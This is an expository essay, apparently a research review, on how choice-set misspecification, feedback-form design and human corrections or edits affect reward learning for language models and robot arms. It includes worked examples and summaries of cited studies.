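These sets were random samples of routes, but people don't overlook options at random. In a fifth grid, the researchers tried a more natural bias. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests the end of a journey, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The robot's set contained just one route she had not considered, and that route avoided the lava. She demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

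There seems to be no published test of the five classes on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that most results of this kind come from work on learning from demonstrations, but they think the results have similar implications for RLHF. The closest evidence on language models comes from experiments with extra options on forms.

### How a choice can teach the opposite of the truth

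In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. For example, suppose the person dislikes lava and knows of two routes, one with 3 squares of lava and one with 6. She demonstrates the route with 3 because she hasn't noticed a third route with only 1. The robot starts out undecided between a reward of −1 and a reward of +1 for each square of lava, and β is 1.

| Routes the robot assumes she considered | Class | Belief that she dislikes lava |
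|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 squares | Correct | 95% |
| 1, 3 and 6 squares | B2 | 72% |
| 1 and 3 squares | B3 | 12% |

In B2, the robot sees that she passed up the route with 1 square of lava, but also that she avoided the one with 6. In B3, it doesn't know about the route with 6, so she seems to have chosen the route with more lava, and the robot concludes that she likes lava.

This can happen only in B3. In the A classes, she picks the best option overall, so nothing in the learner's set can beat it. In B2, the learner's set includes all of her options, so it contains something worse than her choice as long as at least two of her options differ in value.

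### When errors cancel out

Averaged over A1 and A2 together, expected regret is exactly zero under three conditions:

- Each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round, with the first as the person's set and the second as the learner's, or the reverse.
- The person would choose the same option from either set.
- The learner updates its belief with the choice formula and then maximises expected reward.

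Let V(S, c) be the true reward that the learner earns if it assumes set S and observes choice c. If the person's set is X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is V(X, c) − V(Y, c). If we swap the sets, the person still chooses c, and the regret is V(Y, c) − V(X, c). The two regrets sum to zero and are equally likely, so the average is zero. Swapping the sets in an A1 error produces an A2 error, so their averages in the table have equal size and opposite signs (0.04 and −0.04). Swapping the sets in an A3 error produces another A3 error, so the average for A3 is zero.

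The proof is correct, but its conditions rarely hold in practice. A learner that assumes an annotator considered every possible rewrite only ever adds options, so it makes no opposite errors to cancel these out. The second condition also rules out ordinary mistakes, and it fails in both B classes, where the person would have chosen something else from the learner's set.

### An option the form does not have

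So far, the learner's assumptions about which options the person considered have been wrong. A different failure occurs when the feedback form lacks the answer she wants to give. The learner may then infer the wrong preference from her choice, even if it has a correct list of the options on the form.

Choice-set misspecification is harder to detect in feedback collected through a form than in demonstrations. Someone demonstrating a task can do something the learner assumed was impossible, and the learner can notice. An annotator filling in a form can submit only what its designer allowed for, so every record looks valid.

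If two answers give the same dangerous dose, an annotator in a forced comparison must still choose one. That misleads a developer who treats "chosen" as "good", as the KTO experiments did when they turned preferred answers into thumbs up. Comparisons can also suffer from the other failure, because the learner knows which two answers were on the screen but not whether the annotator read both. An annotator who read only one is in the same position as the shopper.

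When a rating scale has no "cannot judge" option, annotators who cannot check an answer tend to rate it near the middle. Suppose 60% of annotators can check a dose and give the right one a 7 and the wrong one a 1, while the others give both a 4. The average ratings are 5.8 and 2.2, a gap of 3.6 instead of the 6 there would be if everyone could check. If only 10% can check, the gap shrinks to 0.6. Ratings, like choice frequencies, can therefore give the least weight to the errors that the fewest people spot.

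When a form has no option for "both", it can hide how many people find an answer acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, where a rater may find both answers reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters say yes. This could mean that 40% think the comment is clearly toxic and 60% think it clearly isn't. It could also mean that 80% would accept either answer and half of them happened to say yes, while the other 20% think the comment clearly isn't toxic. The form produces the same data in both cases, but "toxic" is a reasonable description to 40% of raters in the first and 80% in the second.

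Corrections depend on what the annotator can write. If she knows that a dose is wrong but doesn't know the right one, she may delete the sentence. A learner that assumes she could have written any rewrite will infer that she prefers no dose to the correct dose, which is a B2 error. If the learner compares her edit only with rewrites by pharmacists, the error becomes B3. Her edit may be the worst in that set, and the learner could conclude that she dislikes accurate information. The same problem occurs when people physically correct robots. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the choice set contains every change a person could have made to the position of the robot's arm, but someone without the reach or strength for the best push will use a different one.

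### "None of these"

The obvious remedy for a missing option is to add one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every answer on the form and give that rejection a fixed reward of zero. The probability of choosing answer yᵢ is then

P(yᵢ) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / ( 1 + Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)) ),

where the sum runs over the answers shown and the 1 represents "none of these". Each reward R is the log-odds of choosing that answer over rejecting them all.

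Suppose 30% of annotators choose A, 10% choose B and 60% choose neither. With the reward for "neither" set to zero, the rewards are ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 for A and ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 for B. A forced comparison would give the same gap of 1.10, but the "neither" option also sets the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Rewards for different prompts still aren't on one scale of quality, because people may demand more of medical advice than of a poem.

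Developers have sometimes discarded this information. According to Rho and Lee, the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its creators removed those cases before training. Balancing how often each choice appears in the data is also a mistake. If 60% of annotators reject both answers and 20% choose each, both rewards are −1.10. Resampling so that each of the three choices makes up a third of the data would raise both rewards to zero, making two poor answers look borderline.

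To test the method, Rho and Lee had a small language model write positive film reviews and trained a reward model on 10,000 simulated choices. They then used best-of-n sampling on 1,000 new prompts. As n rose from 1 to 32, the number of bad reviews that the reward model selected and scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210, because more samples gave it more chances to overrate a bad one.

The best review was then checked after 16 samples and again after 32, against a stricter threshold that rises with the number of samples. This cut these false acceptances to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Most of the improvement came from the stricter threshold, since the same reward model with a threshold of zero had accepted 54% of the bad reviews it selected. The extra button supplies the zero point that such a threshold needs. The test also favoured the method, because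 a program made the choices using exactly the formula that the reward model assumed.

Near-copies split the vote here too, which makes each of them look less acceptable. Suppose 60% of annotators would reject an answer and any near-copy of it. Shown alone, the answer gets a reward of −0.41. With one near-copy beside it, each gets 20% of the choices and a reward of −1.10. In a list of nine near-copies, each gets a reward of −2.60, although the answer hasn't changed.

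Real people's standards also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing pairs of models that did not change. Voters could say that both answers were bad, and did so 17% of the time. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase.

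Comparisons were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A reward of zero in the outside-option model would therefore have meant something different at the end of the period, while the order of the answers would have stayed the same. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by subtracting the monthly change in other unchanged pairs, which reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest asking annotators for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability on every comparison. This would also avoid the problem with near-copies, because annotators would judge each answer's acceptability on its own.

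Market researchers have a related problem with surveys that offer a "no purchase" option. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* notes that people may choose it because they know of a better product that the survey doesn't list. An annotator who has used a better chatbot elsewhere could reject an answer for the same reason. This might explain some of the drift on Chatbot Arena, but the data don't include which other chatbots voters had used.

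Ties are easy to misread too, and a tie button is useful only if the learner interprets it correctly. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted ties on such platforms better than the gap between the two models' ratings did. If a question is easy, both models get it right. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1% to 3% in relative terms.

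### Free text

A text box lets an annotator say something that no button covers, such as "both doses are dangerous" or "I can't check this", but the learner again can't see the full set of options. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the choice set for language is everything the person could have said, and each sentence maps to all the behaviours that fit it. As with corrections, a cautious learner would use what the annotator wrote and infer nothing from what she left out.

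### Assuming more options or fewer

When a learner cannot observe the options, it has to assume a set of them. Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a large set, because that makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Economists who study shoppers have reason to recommend a small set instead.

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five products. The researchers then estimated how strongly a product's features affected its appeal, assuming that everyone could choose from all five. When half the people lacked one product, chosen at random, the estimate was 36% too low. When 30% had only two products, it was 57% too low, and collecting more choices would not correct either error.

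Assuming too few options does much less harm. Because the choice formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, a learner can estimate rewards from a subset of the person's true options and lose only some information. But the subset must not depend on which of its members the person chose, as a 2022 correction by Crawford and colleagues explains. If the learner compares A with C only when the person chose A, she will appear to always prefer A to C.

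The cautious reading of a correction, as a choice between the original B and the rewrite B′, breaks this rule. If the annotator had left B alone, there would have been no B′ to compare it with, so the data contain only comparisons in which the rewrite was preferred.

I think the economists' approach is the better default for RLHF. Freedman and colleagues measured performance after one demonstration, but reward models learn from thousands of judgments, so an error that doesn't average out is more serious. Assuming a subset of the person's true options also rules out B3 errors, which occur only when the learner adds an option she lacked. But it is hard to know which options she had.

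Sometimes a developer knows only that a person considered at least κ of n options. Barseghyan and colleagues show that if she picked the best of those she considered, her choice must be among her top n − κ + 1. For example, if an annotator read at least seven of nine answers, the one she picked is among her three favourites. If she may have read only one, the developer can't infer anything about her preferences from her choice. Applying this reasoning to car insurance, they found that more than three in four households must have considered only some of the available deductibles for their choices to make sense.

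### Asking what people considered

The simplest way to learn a rater's choice set is to ask. A feedback form could include questions about which answers the rater read in full, whether she could check the facts, and whether she knew how to fix the fault she found. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for implausible combinations of a choice and an assumed choice set and ask the person about them, but leave this to future work.

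Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for those who could accept both yes and no. In the final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested the idea on 11 rating tasks with nine language models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it with the fuller responses. This is direct evidence that a missing option can mislead language model developers, although it concerns choosing an AI judge, not training a reward model.

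Asking questions has a limit, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. Someone who skipped a warning near the end of an answer may sincerely say that she read the whole answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that collecting more judgments of the same kind is a poor substitute. If the true gap between two answers is 1, identifying the better one with 90% reliability takes at least three judgments when β is 1, but more than 250 when inattention reduces β to 0.1.

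Other measurements, such as response time, may help. In an experiment that the same paper analyses, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time revealed slightly more about the size of the difference than a single choice, which revealed almost nothing. But response times didn't help in ResponseRank's test on real preference data, so the benefit may not carry over to long written answers.

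Repeated choices by the same person are another source of evidence. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, prove that records of such choices can reveal what people considered and what they preferred, if there are few possible choice sets or the records are long enough. Applying the method to breakfast cereal purchases, they found that ignoring hidden choice sets could bias the estimated preferences. Using the method for annotation would require keeping each annotator's judgments together and showing her similar choices many times.

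## Corrections and edits

In a correction, the annotator edits an existing output into one she likes better. For answer B about painkillers, she would replace the wrong dose with the right one and keep the friendly wording. For a demonstration, she would write her own answer without seeing B. For a critique, she would point out a fault without fixing it, for example by writing "the second dose is too high".

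A demonstration gives a good answer but doesn't show that anything was wrong with B. A critique shows where B went wrong, but many rewrites would satisfy it, including one that leaves out the dose. A correction shows where the fault is and fixes it, but doesn't record her reason for the change.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

When an annotator corrects an answer, the learner can treat the edit as a comparison in which the corrected answer was preferred to the original, as an example to imitate, or as a choice among all the changes the annotator could have made.

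For the comparison, training uses the usual loss for pairs, with B′ as the preferred answer. The two texts differ only in the dose, so any gap in reward must come from the dose. An ordinary pair such as A and B differs in tone, clarity and accuracy all at once, so separating these qualities takes many pairs. Direct preference optimisation also benefits. A language model writes from left to right, so B and B′ have the same probability up to the dose, and that part cancels out of the loss. As with any comparison, B′ can be preferred without being good. The preferred text is also always the one a person edited, so a reward model could learn to recognise signs of human editing.

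Imitation trains the policy to make B′ more likely, with the loss −log π(B′ | x). This treats all of B′ as worth copying, including the friendly opening. But B does not appear in the loss, so nothing in it shows that the dose was what she corrected. If B′ has 120 words and she changed one, each of the other 119 counts as much as the one she changed.

The last approach applies Jeon and colleagues' choice formula to all the versions she could have produced, including B. It infers more from a correction because it also counts what she left unchanged as evidence, but it depends on a correct guess about which versions she considered.

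### How a push changes a robot's reward

Researchers have worked out this approach most fully for robots. A robot arm normally treats a push as a disturbance, so it gives way and then returns to its planned path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. They write the reward as

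r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖².

Here φ is a list of features, such as the cup's height above the table, and θ holds their weights. The force of the person's push is u, and λ says how much she dislikes having to push. The robot knows the features but not the right weights. It learns in four steps:

1. The robot plans the path ξ_R that has the highest reward under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, the robot estimates the path ξ_H that she wants. A push lasts only a moment, so the program spreads its effect smoothly along the path: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U. U is the push, μ sets the size of the change and A sets its shape.
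3. The robot adds up each feature along both paths to get the totals Φ, and changes the weights to θ + α( Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ), where α is the learning rate.
4. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

Suppose the push lowers the total for height from 0.8 to 0.5, and α is 1. The weight on height falls by 0.3, so the robot also keeps the cup lower on parts of the path where nobody has pushed it.

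The update in step 3 comes from the choice formula. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people choose ξ_H with probability proportional to exp( θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² ), which favours better paths but also smaller changes. Computing the normalising sum over all possible paths would take too long, so they approximate it using the path the robot had planned. The log-probability then becomes θ · ( Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ) minus the effort term. Effort doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out when the robot looks for the best weights. In effect, the robot compares the person's path only with its own planned path, and ignores the others the person could have chosen.

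Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop, and participants had to push the arm to correct it. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than with an arm that returned to its original plan, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7. They did not find the learning arm more predictable. The learning problem was easy, though, because only one weight was unknown in each task and the researchers had shown participants which path to teach.

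### Accidental changes

A push on a jointed arm rarely changes just one feature. Someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it, and the update in step 3 would then change the weight on tilt too. Members of the same group proposed a remedy in 2018, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe more fully in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. They assume that a person wants to change only one feature at any moment, so the robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes height by −0.3 and tilt by 0.1, the robot updates the weight on height and leaves the weight on tilt unchanged.

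The first test used a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards her body by mistake. She had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. When she pushed with perfect accuracy, the two methods did equally well.

The results with 12 real people were more mixed. When both height and tilt were wrong at the start, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only height was wrong, it kept the weight on tilt more accurate but made the weight on height less accurate. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. The force they used and the time they spent did not differ significantly. The rule is therefore useful mainly for keeping the robot from learning things people didn't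 mean to teach it, and it loses information when someone deliberately changes two things at once.

The basic update also treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets a series of pushes together. That makes sense if, for example, someone pushes the cup down and then straightens it because the first push tilted it.

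### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

Suppose the robot has no feature for tilt. When someone straightens the cup, her push may also lower it slightly, and the robot will wrongly conclude that she cares about height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect this by asking whether the push was an efficient way to change the features that the robot knows. They calculate

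β̂ = k / ( 2λ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ),

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. This is the rationality coefficient from the choice formula, but the robot estimates it from each correction instead of assuming a fixed value.

For example, suppose the person's push has a squared size ‖u‖² of 4. If the smallest push that lowers the cup equally far has a squared size of 3.9, the person's push was an efficient way to lower the cup. If a push with a squared size of 0.4 would have been enough, β̂ is 36 times smaller than in the first case, and the person was probably trying to do something else. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that it has the relevant feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. When this probability is low, the robot barely changes its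 weights.

In the first study, 12 people each pushed the robot once for a known purpose, and β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. In a second study, another 12 people corrected the robot as it worked. When the feature they cared about was missing, the new method kept the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method with a fixed β. The robot still didn't learn what people wanted, but it avoided learning something false. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly.

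The method fails when a known feature happens to explain the correction. Bobu and colleagues saw this with full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop. Since the robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, it inferred with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't choose as the formula assumes.

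More flexible reward models make detection harder because they can fit almost any single correction. This matters for chatbots, whose reward models are large neural networks. Bobu and colleagues expect that it would take many varied corrections to show that no single explanation fits them all.

People can also give corrections by editing the robot's environment. In Ngui, McBeth and Amato's *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person keeps the robot's motion fixed and moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves a laptop away from the arm's path, the laptop must be the reason for the edit, because the motion hasn't changed. Dragging the arm away from the laptop would also change the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge, and either could be the reason for the correction.

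Researchers tested four models on a scene with a cup beside a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. With corrections to the robot's path, all four learned to avoid the area around both objects. With edits that moved the laptop, one model learned something close to the true preference, two avoided too wide an area and one failed. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it isn't known how naturally other people would teach this way.

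### Learning from edits to text

People who use AI to write emails or code often edit the results, so developers can collect corrections without paying annotators. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm for it called CIPHER. CIPHER infers the preferences behind a user's edits and applies them to later answers without retraining the model. It beat the alternatives on two writing tasks in which GPT-4 simulated the user.

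Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use the same tasks to study training. They analyse comparison, imitation and a method that penalises the amount of editing, and show why imitation depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose that, whatever the draft, a user turns it directly into the best possible answer with probability at least γ. Imitating the edited answers then leaves at most 1 − γ of the original distance between the policy and the ideal one. At most 20% of the distance remains if γ is 0.8, but up to 90% may remain if γ is 0.1, however many edits the developer collects.

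Comparisons don't require the edited response to meet such a minimum standard, because an edit only has to improve the draft. But they do require sufficiently varied data and an assumption about how users edit. If the ideal policy is nine times as likely to give B′ as B, users must also be nine times as likely to change B into B′ as to change B′ into B. Under this assumption, edits follow the Bradley-Terry model. It's unclear how well real users fit the assumption, since few people would ever change a correct dose to an incorrect one.

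In the experiments, an AI model played a user who edited drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points and brevity. A strong editor applied the whole list to each draft, while a weak editor applied only a random part of it. Misra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, all from either strong or weak editors. A strong editor then corrected the model's answers to 200 new tasks. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to answer length, so lower is better.

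| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating a weak editor barely improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. Training on comparisons worked better than imitation when the editor was weak, but with a strong editor it made the summaries worse than no training. Policies trained on comparisons, alone or combined with imitation, also tended to repeat themselves, so the researchers had to trim the output. Adding the imitation and comparison losses worked very well for summaries but not for emails. The last method tries all three policies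 on the user and increasingly picks the one that needs the least editing. It was never the best, but its worst shortfall was the smallest of any method.

No people took part, and the score was the amount of editing, so the results don't show whether real users would have preferred the answers.

### Edits based on information the model lacks

An editor may know something that the model doesn't. Many clinicians use AI systems to draft their notes, then correct the drafts before signing them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters from one such product and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. The clinician may well have been right, for instance because she had seen a new laboratory result. But a model that learns to imitate her edit without having seen the result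 learns to make up laboratory results.

Clinicians' edits are not publicly available, so researchers simulated some for hospital discharge summaries. Three small language models wrote drafts, and GPT-5.5 edited them to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. For one model, a measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

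Jeong and colleagues then had an AI model find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they found the original model's summary better supported by the records than that of the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine of the ten.

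The filter makes mistakes. On drafts from one of the models, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported an edit. It agreed with experts about whether an edit expressed a personal preference in only 13 of 25 cases, and removing the edits it classified as personal gave mixed results. The simulation also turned each draft into the equivalent of a complete clinician's note, whereas a busy clinician might fix one error and sign the note.

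### Training on written critiques

Saying what is wrong with a text usually takes less work than rewriting it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) therefore have a person write feedback on an answer and the model produce several revisions. They then select the revision that incorporates the most feedback and train the model to imitate it.

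On summarisation, training on these revisions worked better than training on human-written summaries. Combining the revisions with comparisons worked better than using either alone, and produced summaries of human-level quality.

The approach requires a model that can follow a critique. The forerunner, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), tested whether models could remove up to three particular offensive words from sentences containing up to ten. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. Much smaller models can now do harder editing. The simulated user in Misra and colleagues' main experiments was a 32-billion-parameter model that could revise a text to fit several preferences at once. But following a critique may also take knowledge that the critique doesn't contain, such as the right dose when the model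 is told only that a dose is too high.

### The size of an edit and its importance

Misra and colleagues assume that a draft is worse the more a user has to change it. However, a small edit can fix a serious error. Suppose B has 150 words. Correcting the dose changes one word, or about 0.7% of the text, while rewording a 30-word opening changes 20%, which is 30 times as much. Minimising editing therefore favours a policy that gets the opening right over one that gets the dose right. The robot's update has a similar weakness, because the more a push changes a feature, the more the update changes that feature's weight.

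Misra and colleagues' theory works with any way of scoring edits, so a developer could count a changed dose more heavily than a changed phrase, but someone would have to supply the weights. Sorting edits by type is a partial solution. Jeong and colleagues' software separates changes to medical content from changes to format and style, and it agreed with experts on 18 of 24 edits. But some changes to medical content are trivial. Asking the editor to put a price on the improvement, as Whitfill and Slocum did with comparisons, would measure importance more directly.

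### Why unedited text is not approved text

An annotator who wants to save effort will edit a draft only if she thinks the improvement is worth the trouble. An unedited draft therefore shows only that she saw no change worth making or didn't read it properly. She may also discard a hopeless draft and write her own answer, so the worst drafts can go unedited too.

The danger depends on how the developer uses unedited answers. They are harmless in comparisons, because without a second version there is no pair to learn from. In imitation training, they become examples for the model to copy. If answers are scored by how little users edit them, unedited answers get a perfect score. Asking users to confirm that an answer is good enough to send would at least distinguish approval from silence.

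The learner can also include effort in its model of the annotator. Suppose she fixes the dose in B, which is worth 5 points to her, and leaves the friendly opening. The learner starts with equal probabilities that she likes or dislikes the opening, by 1 point either way. Its model sets β to 1 and includes three options for her: leave B alone, fix the dose, or fix the dose and cut the opening. If the model treats edits as effortless, the probability that she likes the opening rises to 73%. If it subtracts 2 points for the effort of each change, the probability rises only to 56%, because she may have left the opening to save work.

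It is hard to measure how much effort matters to the person making a correction. Bajcsy and colleagues included effort as a term in their model, but their approximation removed it from the weight update. Ngui and colleagues suggest looking at corrections that stop exactly where the result becomes acceptable, which could show how strong a preference is relative to the effort of moving. They have not yet tested this.

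### The limits of the annotator's skill

A correction can only be as good as the annotator can make it. If she replaces one wrong dose with another, the edited response is still dangerous, and a policy trained to imitate it will repeat her mistake. Training a reward model on comparisons between edited and original responses can sometimes overcome this limit. If the model learns from many edits what makes an explanation clearer, it might give a high score to an explanation that none of the annotators could have written. This works only if their edits are usually improvements.

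Physical skill matters in the same way. In one of Bobu and colleagues' tests, people had to show the robot how to keep a cup close to the table. By the robot's measure, the best path was to drop to table height immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration left it unclear what the person wanted, but the robot identified the right feature from all 12 together. Pooling corrections can help when individual attempts are imprecise, but it won't fix a false belief that most annotators share.

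Having an AI model draft the correction reduces the effort and writing skill required. The annotator says what is wrong, the model proposes a new version, and she accepts or rejects it. If she chooses from several drafts, the learner also receives the exact set of options she had. However, a draft may include changes she didn't ask for, and if she overlooks them, her acceptance will count as approval of them. Highlighting every change would make them easier to spot, but to tell whether a changed dose is safe, she would still need to know the right dose or look it up.

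## Experiments that compare and combine the formats

If ratings and comparisons measure the same preferences, the answer with the higher rating should usually win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first paper to test this systematically for language models.

### Ratings against comparisons

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. One group of 13 people rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal. The researchers averaged three people's ratings of each answer and took a majority vote of three people on each comparison. They checked whether the two formats produced the same result for each of 500 pairs. GPT-3.5 judged a larger set of pairs in both formats.

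| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement between the formats in people's feedback involved a tie in one and a winner in the other. Bansal and colleagues rounded average ratings to whole numbers in their analysis of agreement. If they did so here too, answers averaging 4.67 and 5.33 would have counted as equal, so rounding would have produced some of the ties. When both formats yielded a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

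Still, 40.6% agreement is low, because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would agree on 33% of pairs by chance.

Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if everyone had used the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against those of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have added little disagreement. However, the 63.1% figure pooled three people's judgments on each side, which should have removed some noise and raised agreement.

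The researchers also had annotators rate the two answers while seeing them together. These ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as ratings disagreed with comparisons. The disagreement therefore can't come mainly from the difference between giving a number and making a choice. Bansal and colleagues think people focus on different qualities when they see two answers together. But random disagreement could produce the same result, and new annotators would have to repeat the separate ratings to rule it out.

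### Evaluating a policy in the format that trained it

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

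| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model did better when evaluated in the format it was trained on. The advantage is clear only in the first row, because the standard error of a win rate on 553 prompts is about two percentage points. The two reward models were about equally good by people's ratings.

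The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5 evaluated the answers. With a different type of reward model, training on ratings led 47.7% to 42.0% under rating evaluation and trailed 43.9% to 47.3% under comparison evaluation. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used the same loss for both reward models, so the loss function was not the cause. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, and a reward model that imitates GPT-3.5's ratings should do well when GPT-3.5 rates the answers.

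A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format can therefore overestimate how much the policy has improved.

### Close calls or different criteria

People can reverse a preference when they express it in a different way. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets and also to put a price on each one. If one bet has an 80% chance of winning $5 and another has a 10% chance of winning $40, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. One common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

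These reversals mostly go in one direction. People who choose the long shot rarely put a higher price on the likely win. Random mistakes would not produce such a one-sided pattern, so people must weigh the odds and the prize differently when they choose than when they set a price.

Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers might disagree because people use different criteria in each format, or because they are unsure about close pairs. If people are unsure, the disagreements should occur mostly among close pairs and should not favour any particular quality. If they use different criteria, answers with some quality, such as accuracy or liveliness, should do consistently better in one format than in the other.

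Bansal and colleagues found some evidence for each explanation. When both formats produced a winner, the average gap in ratings was 1.58 points on a seven-point scale if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they disagreed. Annotators were also more divided over the pairs on which the formats disagreed. Both results fit the noise explanation, although a gap of 1.28 points isn't tiny.

The evidence that raters and people making comparisons use different criteria comes from annotators' written explanations. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that had to follow a long list of rules. People who compared the two answers preferred the livelier one by two votes to one, and one of them called the other answer boring. Separate raters gave the livelier answer a 2 because it broke the rules, and gave the duller one a 4. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which raters favour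 dense answers and people making comparisons favour accurate ones. A few examples don't establish which qualities each format favours. Length made no difference in people's comparisons, where the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

AI judges provide more evidence because the same judge can rate and compare answers many times. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from one model, as they often do in RLHF. The most consistent judge's scores matched its comparisons on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones.

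That drop supports the noise explanation, and a small study of people had a similar result. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions. Two students judged each pair, each seeing the answers in a different order. They disagreed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, even though everyone used the same format.

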